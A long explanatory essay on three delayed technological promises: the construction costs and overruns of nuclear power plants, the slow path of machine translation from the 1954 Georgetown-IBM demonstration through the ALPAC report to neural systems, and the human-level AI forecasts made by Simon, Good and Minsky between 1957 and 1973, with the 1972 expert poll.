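A nuclear plant is expensive to build and fairly cheap to run. Analysts calculate the cost of its electricity by spreading the construction cost over the plant's life, adding the yearly running costs and dividing by the yearly output. A speaker at Harvard's Belfer Center explains that the construction cost has two parts. The first is the overnight cost, which is what the plant would cost if the builder could finish it in one night and pay no interest. The second is the interest that builds up during construction, before the plant can sell electricity.

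Suppose a plant has an overnight cost of $6,200 per kilowatt, a US Department of Energy estimate for a well-run project of a new type, quoted by the policy analyst Roger Pielke. The other figures are round assumptions. The builder spends the money evenly over six years and pays 7% interest after inflation. The owner then repays the total over 40 years at the same rate, runs the plant at 90% of full output and spends $30 per megawatt-hour on fuel, staff and maintenance.

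Interest during construction adds 23% to the bill, bringing it to about $7,650 per kilowatt. Repaying that over 40 years takes 7.5% of it each year, or $574. Each kilowatt of capacity produces 7.88 megawatt-hours a year (8,760 hours × 0.9 ÷ 1,000), so construction adds $73 to the cost of each megawatt-hour. Running costs bring the total to $103 per megawatt-hour. If construction takes twelve years instead, with everything else the same, the price rises by 18%.

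| | Built in 6 years | Built in 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight cost per kilowatt | $6,200 | $6,200 |
| Cost per kilowatt including interest | $7,650 | $9,560 |
| Construction cost per megawatt-hour | $73 | $91 |
| Fuel, staff and maintenance per megawatt-hour | $30 | $30 |
| Total per megawatt-hour | $103 | $121 |

The construction cost per megawatt-hour also depends on how much electricity a plant produces. If the six-year plant ran at 60% of capacity instead of 90%, each megawatt-hour would have to cover $109 of construction cost. American reactors averaged only 66% in 1990 but reached 90% by 2002, according to Bodansky. This made electricity from existing plants a good deal cheaper, but it did not reduce what they had cost to build.

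### How far the American estimates were off

The best record of the overruns is the Energy Information Administration's 1986 report, *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs*. It covers 75 plants that utilities began building between 1966 and 1977 and expected to have running by the end of 1986. The agency compared the estimates utilities filed at several stages of construction with the final results. The costs below are average overnight costs per kilowatt in 1982 dollars, so neither inflation nor interest explains the overruns.

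| Construction began | Plants | First estimate | Estimate at 90% complete | Actual cost | Actual ÷ first estimate | Months to build: first estimate / actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | $298 | $583 | $623 | 2.1 | 52 / 91 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | $361 | $877 | $1,062 | 2.9 | 55 / 107 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | $404 | $1,105 | $1,407 | 3.5 | 59 / 132 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | $594 | $1,773 | $1,891 | 3.2 | 65 / 131 |
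| 1974–75 | 14 | $615 | $2,160 | $2,346 | 3.8 | 68 / 132 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | $794 | $1,937 | $2,132 | 2.7 | 74 / 112 |

Utilities raised their initial cost estimates over time, but the estimates stayed below actual costs. Utilities that started building in 1974–75 expected to pay $615 per kilowatt, slightly less than plants begun eight years earlier actually cost. Even when a plant was 90% finished, they underestimated its final cost. Schedules slipped as badly, with plants begun in 1970–71 taking an average of about six years longer than estimated.

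The apparent improvement in the last row is probably a selection effect. A plant begun in 1976 was included only if its owner expected to finish it by 1986, so the slowest projects are missing. The agency also had to use current estimates as the final costs of eight unfinished plants, which makes the overruns look a little smaller than they were.

The average cost of building a nuclear plant, including interest, rose from about $700 per kilowatt for plants begun in 1966–67 to about $3,100 for those begun in 1974–75. About three-quarters of the increase came from using more labour, materials, equipment and land, and the rest came from financing and from input prices that rose faster than inflation. Since construction made up roughly 70% of the cost of nuclear electricity, the agency estimated that tripling construction costs would raise the cost of the electricity by more than 140%.

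With other factors held constant, a 1% longer construction period also went with a 1.2% higher overnight cost. If that relationship held for a doubling of construction time, the overnight cost of the plant in the worked example would be about 2.3 times as high, and its electricity would cost around $239 per megawatt-hour instead of $121. That extrapolates the relationship a long way, and the agency cautioned that delay was not itself the cause. It thought long schedules were a proxy for things it could not measure, such as design changes, rebuilding to meet new rules, and idle or demoralised workers.

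### France, South Korea and the quarrel over the data

For years most research on nuclear costs dealt with the United States and France. Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that French builders typically finished the 900-megawatt plants of the late 1970s and early 1980s in 65 to 90 months, when American projects routinely took 150 to 200. French costs rose only modestly within that series but jumped with the move to more complex designs. In 2010 the energy researcher Arnulf Grubler called the French programme a case of "negative learning by doing", meaning that plants became more expensive as the builders gained experience.

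In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus objected that these studies covered only about a quarter of the world's reactors. They assembled overnight costs for 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea, 58% of all reactors ever built. Costs rose much more steeply in the United States than elsewhere, and in South Korea they fell continuously. The Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear research group where two of the three worked, concludes that nuclear technology has "no inherent cost escalation trend". South Korea skipped the expensive demonstration stage because it began by importing large reactors. A single company designs, builds and runs its plants.

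Within weeks, Grubler and two specialists on American costs responded with *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016). They argue that overnight costs hide much of the problem, because slow construction and the interest it adds are a large part of nuclear power's risk. They put the full cost of the French programme at €106 billion, against €73 billion in the dataset. Of the €33 billion difference, €23 billion was interest and €10 billion was engineering, labour and start-up costs that the French auditors had left out. They also point out that South Korea is the only one of the seven countries where costs fell in the modern era, and that no outsider has audited its figures, which come from its own nuclear utility.

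Koomey and colleagues also complained that nobody could check the dataset, which the Breakthrough Institute now offers for download. Despite the tone of the dispute, both sides say that costs depend heavily on national circumstances, so there is no single world trend. The dataset shows fairly convincingly that the American experience was extreme. It is much weaker evidence that nuclear power gets cheaper with practice, because that claim depends on one country's unaudited accounts.

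### Why the costs rose

Many people in the industry blame regulation, especially after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Costs and building times shot up for American plants then under construction. Costs had been rising even before the accident. The Energy Information Administration found that, after allowing for other factors, overnight costs were about 9% higher for each year later that construction began, and it attributed this mainly to tighter rules. But it had no direct measure of regulation and used the starting date instead, which also reflects anything else that changed over time.

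Koomey and colleagues accept that the Three Mile Island accident raised costs, but note that 40% of all American reactor cancellations came before it. Some projects also went well under the same federal rules. The owners of St. Lucie 2 in Florida, one of the last reactors of that generation, finished it in six years for $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. Regulation probably badly hurt projects that were already slow, because each extra year brought more new rules to meet.

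Other analysts put more weight on design and organisation. France had one utility, one reactor manufacturer and a few standard designs, while in early 1998 the United States had 44 separate operators for 105 reactors. Bodansky lists this standardisation among the reasons for French success, along with a lack of domestic fossil fuels and fewer opportunities for opponents to go to court. Organisation also appears to have mattered within the United States, where utilities that managed their own construction built plants for about 35% less than those that hired an outside manager. These utilities' costs fell as they gained experience, while outside contractors' experience had no measurable effect on costs.

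Builders also expected larger reactors to be cheaper per kilowatt. By the Energy Information Administration's estimate, a reactor 25% larger should have cost 12% less per kilowatt, but it also took 18% longer to build, which was associated with a 22% increase in cost per kilowatt. Together, these figures imply a cost about 7% higher. An Idaho National Laboratory analysis of American cost records found that the nuclear technology itself was not the main cost driver, which is consistent with the ordinary problems of very large construction projects.

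Lost skills matter more for recent plants. After Three Mile Island, nobody in the United States started building another reactor until 2009, so companies had to find suppliers and train workers almost from scratch. South Korea has kept building reactors since the 1980s. It's hard to say how much of the cost gap between the two countries this explains, since South Korea also differs in wages, regulation and ownership.

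The Energy Information Administration said in 1986 that it could not separate the effects of regulation on costs from those of poor management, and later work hasn't really settled the question. The best-supported view is probably that costs stay under control when one experienced organisation builds the same design repeatedly under stable rules. The United States had none of those conditions in the 1970s.

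### New reactors, at higher prices

Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. They were the first reactors that American builders had both started and finished since the 1970s. According to Pielke's source, Vogtle 3 cost close to $10,000 per kilowatt, while South Korean plants cost $2,000 to $4,000. In the worked example, even with a six-year build, $10,000 per kilowatt would add $117 to the cost of each megawatt-hour, and the South Korean range would add $23 to $47. In July 2025 the British government approved Sizewell C, a 3.2-gigawatt pair of reactors, at an estimated £38 billion, or nearly £12,000 per kilowatt.

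Governments are nevertheless planning large expansions of nuclear power again. In May 2025 President Trump set a goal of raising American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050, with ten large reactors under construction by 2030. McKinsey reports that technology companies are investing in nuclear power for their data centres, and that China accounts for half of recent new reactors. The Department of Energy thinks advanced reactors may have to come down to about $3,600 per kilowatt before utilities order them in large numbers, and that it might take 10 to 20 reactors to reach the lowest cost. A low price is again being forecast, but this time the forecast depends on someone paying for the expensive early plants.

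Working reactors therefore arrived on time, within a few years of Strauss's speech, but cheap electricity did not. During the 1970s, new American plants lost whatever chance they had of a competitive price. Utilities that started building in 1968 got reactors that worked, but they had expected to pay an average of $361 per kilowatt and ended up paying $1,062.

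## Machine translation: promised in 1954, useful decades later

In January 1954, the developers of machine translation thought that working systems were three to five years away. Most people had no access to one until the late 1990s. Machine translation eventually became almost free, unlike nuclear power stations, which arrived on time but never became cheap.

### The 1954 demonstration

On January 7, 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into a computer, which printed them in English. One translation read, "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The New York Times reported the demonstration on its front page. Leon Dostert, who led the project at Georgetown University, had been Eisenhower's wartime interpreter and had set up the simultaneous interpreting at the Nuremberg trials.

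Dostert forecast that machine translation in important fields and between several languages might well be a fact "five, perhaps three, years hence", according to press reports that the historian John Hutchins reprinted in *The Georgetown-IBM demonstration, 7th January 1954* (1994). IBM's Cuthbert Hurd expected to have a purpose-built translating computer in the same three to five years. Dostert also guessed that 100 rules would be enough for a 20,000-word vocabulary, as Hutchins notes in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*. But he called the demonstration "a Kitty Hawk" and cautioned that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one.

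The program had a dictionary of about 250 word stems and endings, each with no more than two English equivalents, and six rules for choosing between equivalents and ordering the words. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, traces how it translated the Russian for "of angle". The stem *ugl-* can mean "coal" or "angle", and the dictionary listed them in that order. A code on the stem made the program check the next entry, the ending *-a*, whose number, 222, selected the second equivalent. Another rule then translated the ending as "of" and moved it in front of "angle". The program never identified which words were nouns or verbs, or analyzed the structure of the sentence.

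The 1954 demonstration worked because the developers had chosen the sentences and written the dictionary to suit them. The sentences included no negatives, questions or compound sentences. The rules could use only neighbouring entries, and a Russian case ending got either one fixed English preposition or nothing. New chemistry sentences would have worked if they had followed the same patterns, but the general sentences that journalists liked best relied on codes written specially for them. In ordinary text a word may have many possible translations, and the clue to the right one may be several sentences away, so a bigger dictionary would have created more choices than the rules could resolve. Georgetown's researchers got money for a full-scale project in 1956, studied the 1954 coding for a few months, found these limits and abandoned it.

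The demonstration did succeed in raising money, though. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, estimated that the field grew from the equivalent of three full-time researchers worldwide in 1952, spending about $10,000 a year, to 200 to 250 in 1958, spending $3 million.

### Bar-Hillel's box in the pen

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had been the first person appointed to work on machine translation, at MIT in 1951. By 1960 he thought his colleagues were pursuing an unattainable goal. His best-known argument, in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), uses the sentence "The box was in the pen," which follows a description of a little boy looking for his toy box and finally finding it.

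"Pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure for small children, and many languages have different words for the two. An English reader immediately chooses the playpen, knowing that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen. Neither the passage nor any dictionary or grammar of the time supplied that knowledge. Nearby words can also mislead a program. If it takes "inkstand" as a sign of a writing pen, it will translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but mistranslate "The inkstand was in the pen."

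Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum did much to start the field, had suggested that enough surrounding words would determine the meaning of any word. Bar-Hillel replied that this was true only for readers who already knew about the world. To do the same, a machine would need "a universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Even an encyclopedia would not be enough, because people constantly infer facts they have never stored. For example, someone who knows that a room has eight chairs can infer that it has more than five.

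Bar-Hillel did not know how common such sentences were, and he accepted that a whole scientific article might contain none. But he concluded that as long as they turned up sometimes, a machine could not match a qualified translator without a human editor to check its work.

Bar-Hillel also thought that early success had made people underestimate the work left. A 20-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English versions, counting every meaning of every word. If a program settles 16 of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four, only 3⁴ = 81 versions remain. But those four words are the hard ones, and he expected them to take many times the effort already spent.

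He still thought a computer working with a human editor could soon compete commercially with ordinary translation, and that the pursuit of full automation was delaying this. He particularly disliked the idea of settling for smooth output that was about 95% correct, since readers might not notice which 5% was wrong.

### The ALPAC inquiry

The Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA paid for most of the American research. At their request, the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, which first met in April 1964 and published its report in November 1966. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) lists the members: John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, the chairman; John Carroll, a psychologist; Eric Hamp and Charles Hockett, linguists; Alan Perlis, a computer scientist; and David Hays and Anthony Oettinger,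 former machine translation researchers who had become disillusioned. Hockett resigned before the writing began. Oettinger (1963) had already written that the notion of fully automatic, high-quality translation "blossomed like a vigorous weed". He was hardly neutral, but much of the committee's case rested on measurements.

To assess quality, Carroll compared three human and three machine translations of passages from a Russian book. Thirty-six people, half of whom knew no Russian, rated the intelligibility of individual sentences on a nine-point scale. The human translations averaged 7.4 to 8.3 and the machine translations 4.7 to 5.7 (ALPAC, 1966). A score of 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea, but only after considerable study. In a separate test on physics texts, people reading raw machine output were 21% slower and had 29% lower comprehension than those reading a human translation.

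The comparison of speed and cost centred on an Air Force unit in Ohio that translated by computer and had editors correct the output. Its main competitor was the Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS), a federal office that sent work to specialists who translated part-time at home.

| Method | Cost per 1,000 Russian words | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force machine translation with human editing | $36 | 109 days on average |
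| Air Force staff translators | $40 | Not given |
| Outside contractors | $33 | 65 days, plus 1.3 days per 1,000 words |
| JPRS | $21.60 | 50 pages in 15 days |

Editing, production and queues between steps took up most of the 109 days for machine translation. The $36 figure excluded overheads, so the real cost gap was wider.

Raw output, with no editing, cost only $7.63 per 1,000 words, but it took longer to read. ALPAC estimated the extra time at 0.08 hours per 1,000 words for each reader, which at $10 an hour comes to 80 cents. With N readers, the saving over JPRS in dollars per 1,000 words was therefore

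21.60 − 7.63 − 0.80N.

By this formula, raw machine translation was already cheaper for a document that only one person wanted to read, saving $13.17 per 1,000 words, but the advantage disappeared at 18 readers. One agency routinely printed 175 copies of most of its translations, and with 175 readers the machine would lose about $126 per 1,000 words. This treats every copy as read from beginning to end, which must exaggerate the loss. ALPAC thought there were too few documents with a single reader to justify the computer.

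The committee also found no shortage of translators. JPRS had about 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The government spent about $13 million a year on translation, and over ten years it had put roughly $20 million into machine translation and related research. ALPAC concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", using "machine translation" to mean translation without a human editor.

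The committee recommended supporting computational linguistics as a science, whether or not it ever helped translators. Pierce suggested $2.5 million to $3 million a year for this, spread over four or five centres. ALPAC also wanted practical work on measuring quality, reducing delays and giving translators better tools. It was impressed by a West German military agency whose computer printed a glossary of the technical terms in each text. In a test with four translators, those working without the glossary took 66% longer on average, and those who had it made a third fewer errors.

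### Whether ALPAC caused the funding cut

Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, agrees that the translations were poor and that the committee was right to be sceptical. But he thinks the committee made an unfair comparison when it printed sentences from the 1954 demonstration beside recent machine translations of a real article and remarked that the older ones were more readable. The 1954 system could translate only sentences of the kind its designers had prepared. The committee also considered only the American government's need for Russian documents in English, and ignored international business and all other language pairs.

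He also disputes the $20 million figure. It included $59,000 for ALPAC itself, $1.36 million for linguistic research at the University of Pennsylvania that had little to do with translation, and Air Force grants that may have been spent largely on computer equipment. He estimates the true figure was closer to $12 million to $13 million.

Hutchins says that the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years and made the subject almost shameful to work on. But he points out that several projects had already closed, at the universities of Washington and Michigan in 1962 and at Harvard in 1964, and that Georgetown received no funding after 1963. Two others continued after the report, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975.

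ALPAC's list of grants shows that funding trends differed among sponsors. Air Force support fell from $1.5 million in fiscal 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, jumped to $2 million in 1964, and dropped to $680,000 the next year. The National Science Foundation's grants dated 1964, however, add up to about $1.5 million, more than in any earlier year. Military and intelligence money was probably unreliable whatever ALPAC said, so the report may have mattered most at the foundation, the only sponsor whose support had been rising steadily. This was all several years before the wider decline in AI funding in the 1970s.

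### What happened during the wait

Research continued in Europe, Canada and Japan, and a few systems came into practical use. Peter Toma, who had left the Georgetown project in 1962, developed Systran. The US Air Force adopted it in 1970 and the European Commission in 1976, mostly for rough drafts and for reading foreign material. In Canada, a system called Météo began translating public weather forecasts from English into French in 1977. Forecasts use a small vocabulary and the same few sentence patterns every day, so the task resembled the 1954 demonstration.

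Tools for translators also did well, as ALPAC had hoped. In the 1960s the European Coal and Steel Community had a program that searched old sentences for those most like the one a translator was struggling with. In the early 1990s companies began selling "translation memory" software, which worked similarly but on whole documents, retrieving earlier human translations of matching sentences.

Research on automatic translation revived in the 1980s and turned to statistics in the 1990s, according to Hutchins (2010), in *Machine Translation*. The change began at IBM, where researchers gave up writing rules and estimated probabilities from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. To translate a French sentence f, their program looked for the English sentence e with the highest value of

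P(e) × P(f | e).

The first term is the probability of e as an English sentence, so it favours fluent sentences. The second is the probability of f given e, so it favours sentences with the right meaning. This approach needed large amounts of digital bilingual text, and researchers in 1954 had almost none.

In the mid-2010s, neural networks replaced these separate estimates with a single model, trained on pairs of sentences to produce a translation one word at a time. Google began switching its translation service to neural networks in 2016 and reported 60% fewer errors on average, although it had tested the system on isolated, simple sentences. The large language models that followed trained on far more text, most of it not paired with translations.

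A current model given Bar-Hillel's passage about the toy box will normally translate "pen" as "playpen". It acquired enough everyday knowledge, or a good enough substitute, by training on huge quantities of text, without anyone writing an encyclopedia for it. Weaver's faith in context was better founded than Bar-Hillel allowed, but the context had to include billions of sentences from other documents.

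### How late it was

Dostert's forecast of "five, perhaps three, years" allows any date up to 1959, so the table measures the delay from that year. He did not say how good the translations would be or how many people would use them, and the length of the delay depends heavily on both.

| Milestone | Arrived | Signed error |
|---|---|---|
| Rough gist for specialists (Georgetown systems at two nuclear laboratories) | 1963 | +4 years |
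| Routine use in one narrow field (Météo) | 1977 | +18 years |
| Rough gist for anyone online (the free Babel Fish website) | 1997 | +38 years |
| Everyday use | 2006 to 2016 | +47 to +57 years |
| Professional quality for routine text in major languages | Early 2020s | +61 to +65 years |
| Professional quality for any text | Not yet | At least +67 years |

The dates for everyday use run from Google Translate's launch to the year Google reported more than 500 million users. The dates for professional quality are a matter of judgement. In 2018 Microsoft announced that its system translated Chinese news as well as human translators did. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk then had professional translators compare whole documents instead of single sentences, and the translators preferred the human versions.

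Dostert's forecast was arguably only four years early, since he had spoken of "important functional areas" and by 1963 scientists willing to puzzle through bad English were reading machine translations. Measured against the "quick, accurate and easy" translation that the newspapers had promised, it was at least half a century early.

### Translators' work in 2025 and 2026

General-purpose language models can now translate ordinary documents between common languages, and their drafts often need little correction. They are weaker in languages with little written material online. Literature, contracts and medical instructions still need a qualified person, partly because someone has to be accountable for mistakes. Bar-Hillel's worry about smooth but wrong translations is more relevant now than in 1960, when machine output was usually too clumsy to mislead readers.

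Machine translation has affected translators gradually, and so far the effect is clearer in their pay and the kind of work on offer than in the loss of the job itself. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes, economists at Oxford, estimated in 2025 that the United States would have added about 28,000 more translation jobs between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income.

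Much of the remaining work is correcting machine drafts. ALPAC tested this with 23 translators in the 1960s. Eight found it harder than translating from scratch, eight found it easier, and most of the others saw little difference. The fastest translators tended to slow down and the slowest to speed up, and half the group said they would do it regularly for less money.

### Whether the sceptics were right

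ALPAC's pessimism about machine translation was mostly right for the twenty years after 1966. Météo and Systran were useful, but no machine could translate general text well without a human editor.

The committee did not forecast the next sixty years, but it printed a letter from Victor Yngve, who ran MIT's translation project and agreed that the systems of the time served no useful purpose without editing. Yngve was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible, but said it was "anybody's guess how soon". He expected it to be affordable once it worked because computers were improving rapidly. His forecast has held up better than Dostert's or that of Bar-Hillel, who had claimed a near-proof that high-quality automatic translation was unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether".

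ALPAC's larger mistake was to dismiss unmet demand for translation. It knew that one free government translation programme received five times as many requests as it could meet, but it refused to count this as a shortage because "the demand for almost any free commodity is insatiable". Thirty-one years later, Babel Fish offered free translation to anyone with an internet connection, and it mostly translated pages that only one person wanted to read.

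## Human-level AI: the forecasts of 1957 to 1973 and their aftermath

Translation was one of many tasks that early computer scientists hoped to automate. A few of the most prominent also expected machines to match people at every kind of intellectual work, perhaps by about 1980. People now cite these forecasts as a classic case of technological overconfidence. The forecasters were too optimistic, but the best-known quotations are misleading about what they said and how many of their colleagues agreed.

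### The forecasts and their dates

Most of the famous statements come from Herbert Simon, whose chess prediction was off by thirty years; Marvin Minsky, who helped organise the 1956 Dartmouth conference that gave artificial intelligence its name; and I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, tracked down many of the original texts and read them in context.

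| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon (with Newell) | Machines can handle the full range of problems that people have applied their minds to | "In a visible future" |
| 1959 | Good | A "really useful artificial brain" | About 1979 (range 1972 to 1989) |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines are capable of any work a man can do | 1980 |
| 1961 | Minsky | Machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" | "Within our lifetime" |
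| 1962 | Good | A machine designs its own successor and science advances explosively | 1978 |
| 1965 | Good | An "ultraintelligent machine", far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity | More likely than not by 2000 |
| 1967 | Minsky | The problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" | "Within a generation" |
| 1970 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine | 1994, give or take ten years |

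Simon set no date for the forecast in the 1957 sentence. His ten-year limit applied to four narrower predictions in the same speech: that a computer would become chess champion, that one would prove an important new theorem, that one would compose music critics would take seriously, and that psychological theories would take the form of computer programs. He also said that machines that think, learn and create already existed. The mathematician Richard Bellman called it irresponsible to use such words without defining them, according to Gigerenzer and Goldstein.

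Good gave the most detailed forecasts. His 1959 guess was 20 years multiplied or divided by 1.5, or about 13 to 30 years. It applied only if someone built the machine within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he explained why he expected progress to speed up. He thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One with the potential of a human baby would cost many times more, but one with the potential of the baby Newton would cost only slightly more than that. People could then teach the machine how it worked and ask it to design a better one. He put the cost at 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or roughly $50 million to $5 billion.

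By 1970 Good's central date for an ultraintelligent machine had moved to 1994, 24 years away. His first guess, made eleven years earlier, had put it 20 years away. No machine yet meets his definition of ultraintelligence, so the 1970 forecast is at least 22 years late, counting from the end of its range.

### What the early programs could do

Simon based his optimism on working programs, though he warned that there were still very few. The extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) mention one program that learned to tell the letter A from the letter O, one that designed small electric motors and one that composed music. Simon, Newell and their colleague Cliff Shaw had written the Logic Theorist, which searched for proofs of theorems in logic, using heuristics, or rules of thumb, to choose which steps to try.

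Other programs soon matched people at tasks considered signs of intelligence. Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* reports that by 1960 a geometry program was proving theorems at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students and making similar mistakes. Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned to play as well as a good county player, and much better than Samuel.

Many of the first AI researchers believed that a few general principles explained all intelligent behaviour, so principles found in chess could be applied elsewhere. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) argues that this early optimism was a reasonable mistake. The Dartmouth organisers were used to solving hard problems by starting with simple models. Computers already did mathematics that few people could manage, and nobody had good reason to suspect that understanding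 English would be much harder. But the IBM 701, which one of the organisers had designed, had a memory of only 73,728 bits. Anyone who expected human-level AI from such machines was also assuming that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary.

The combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a search goes deeper, held the programs back. A chess player usually has about 30 legal moves. Looking two moves ahead for each side means considering about 30⁴ = 810,000 sequences, and following a game of 40 moves a side to the end would mean considering 30⁸⁰, or about 10¹¹⁸. Chess programs therefore look a few moves ahead, give each resulting position a rough score, and choose the move that leads to the best score if the opponent also plays well.

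Knowledge of the subject can greatly narrow a search. Michie's *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) gives the example of DENDRAL, a program that identified chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. One compound's formula allowed 11,428,365 structures. The program's chemical rules and one kind of measurement cut these to 22,366, and a second kind of measurement left only one. On certain classes of compound, DENDRAL outperformed chemists with doctorates.

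But people had to supply the knowledge, including the best way to look at a problem, which programs could not find for themselves. John McCarthy illustrated this with a puzzle that asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a checkerboard after two opposite corners are removed. There are far too many arrangements to try one by one. A person who thinks about colours can see at once that the dominoes cannot fit, because the missing corners are the same colour and every domino covers one square of each colour.

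Everyday skills were even harder to program, because people don't know how they do them. Two MIT researchers quoted in Burck's *Will the Computer Outwit Man?* (1964) pointed out that someone who recognises a pattern often cannot say how they did it. Michie, who worked on robots at Edinburgh, wrote that everyone is a grandmaster at walking around and handling objects, after a lifetime of practice, and so mistakes these skills for easy ones. By his account, getting to the Moon and back was easier for the Apollo computer than going to the tobacconist would be for a robot. The flight followed a few known equations, whereas the robot might find the stairs blocked or the front door locked.

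### Two quotations in context

Simon's 1960 forecast that machines would within twenty years be capable of "any work that a man can do" comes from a passage about which jobs people would keep. He expected people to keep jobs in rough physical surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, along with some problem solving and face-to-face services. His reason was comparative advantage. Suppose a machine does ten times as much bookkeeping per hour as a person, but only twice as much earth-moving. If machine time is scarce, it makes sense to use the machines for bookkeeping and have people move the earth, even though the machines are better at both.

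Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have been talking about human-level AI. That seems a little generous, since comparative advantage would still apply if machines could do everything. Read literally, Simon's sentence forecasts a technical ability that machines lacked in 1980 and still lack for much physical work, so it is at least 46 years late. But the passage does show that Simon did not expect machines to have taken everyone's job by 1980.

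The other quotation is probably unusable. In November 1970 Life magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. Minsky denied saying it, and two histories of AI report that he wrote a rebuttal at the time. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey and had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said the article described demonstrations that never happened and that many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that Shakey could travel about the Moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

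Muehlhauser did not find a copy of the rebuttal, and Minsky's later account of his own views is hard to check. Minsky said that he agreed at the time with McCarthy's estimate of four to four hundred years, but the earliest record of him quoting it dates from 1981. His 1967 book is a safer source, and its forecast of "within a generation" is also optimistic. But serious researchers still cite the Life article, including Armstrong and colleagues, who use it as an example of the claim that AI was "just around the corner".

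### The 1972 poll

A 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, which Michie published, is better evidence of what researchers in general thought. Respondents estimated how long it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. By Muehlhauser's reading, 27% answered 20 years or less (by 1992), 32% between 20 and 50 years, and 42% more than 50 years (after 2022). The percentages total 101 because of rounding.

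*Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) gives the poll's median forecast as 50 years, longer than in almost any later survey up to 2015. The median is imprecise, though, because the poll seems to have offered only five answers. If the forecasts in the middle group were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median would be about 42 years, or 2014.

The poll has other problems. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were, and Grace counts 63 of them, not 67. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says it is unclear who ran the poll. It also says almost all the participants expected to wait more than twenty years, which conflicts with the 27% figure unless those who chose "20 years" meant slightly longer.

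Even so, only about a quarter of the respondents expected a wait as short as the twenty years Simon had forecast. Some of the difference may be due to timing, since researchers had had twelve more years to discover how hard the problem was. But Good named 1994 only two years before the poll, and most respondents probably expected a later date. A year after the poll, *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) described machines as "still remote" from human-level thought.

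Famous quotations are a poor sample of expert opinion because optimists have more reason to publish a date. Most early AI publications did not discuss how soon human-level machines might arrive, and the collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined has only five made by the first AI scientists before 1971. Those five are good evidence that some leaders of the field were badly wrong, but not of how many of their colleagues made the same mistake.

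### Critics of the forecasts

Some well-placed people doubted the forecasts from the start. One was John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, who later chaired the ALPAC inquiry into machine translation. At a 1961 panel, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade him that he was too pessimistic about computers. When Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM machine would eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?"

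Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and another Dartmouth organiser, told the same panel that pattern recognition and translation might require a new type of computer. He imagined one in which groups of components shared each function, so nobody could say what any single part was for. This fairly describes the neural networks that now do both jobs, although they run on conventional digital chips. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

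*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 RAND Corporation report by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, was the most substantial criticism. He argued that AI research kept repeating a cycle of early success, then grand claims, then unexpected difficulties. He thought this happened because people do not think by following explicit rules. They use context to understand ambiguous sentences, and they recognise objects without knowing how, but the programs of the time had nothing equivalent.

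Armstrong and colleagues and Muehlhauser both find Dreyfus's report impressive in hindsight, and right for roughly the right reasons. Hand-written rules did fail at language and perception for decades. They also credit him with saying that good chess programs were a long way off. That was true of programs that could match champions, but less true of programs that could match ordinary players, as Mac Hack VI could within a few years. His worst mistake was to treat the weaknesses of 1960s programming as limits of digital computers. He wrote that "the boundary may be near" and recommended looking to non-digital machines in the long run.

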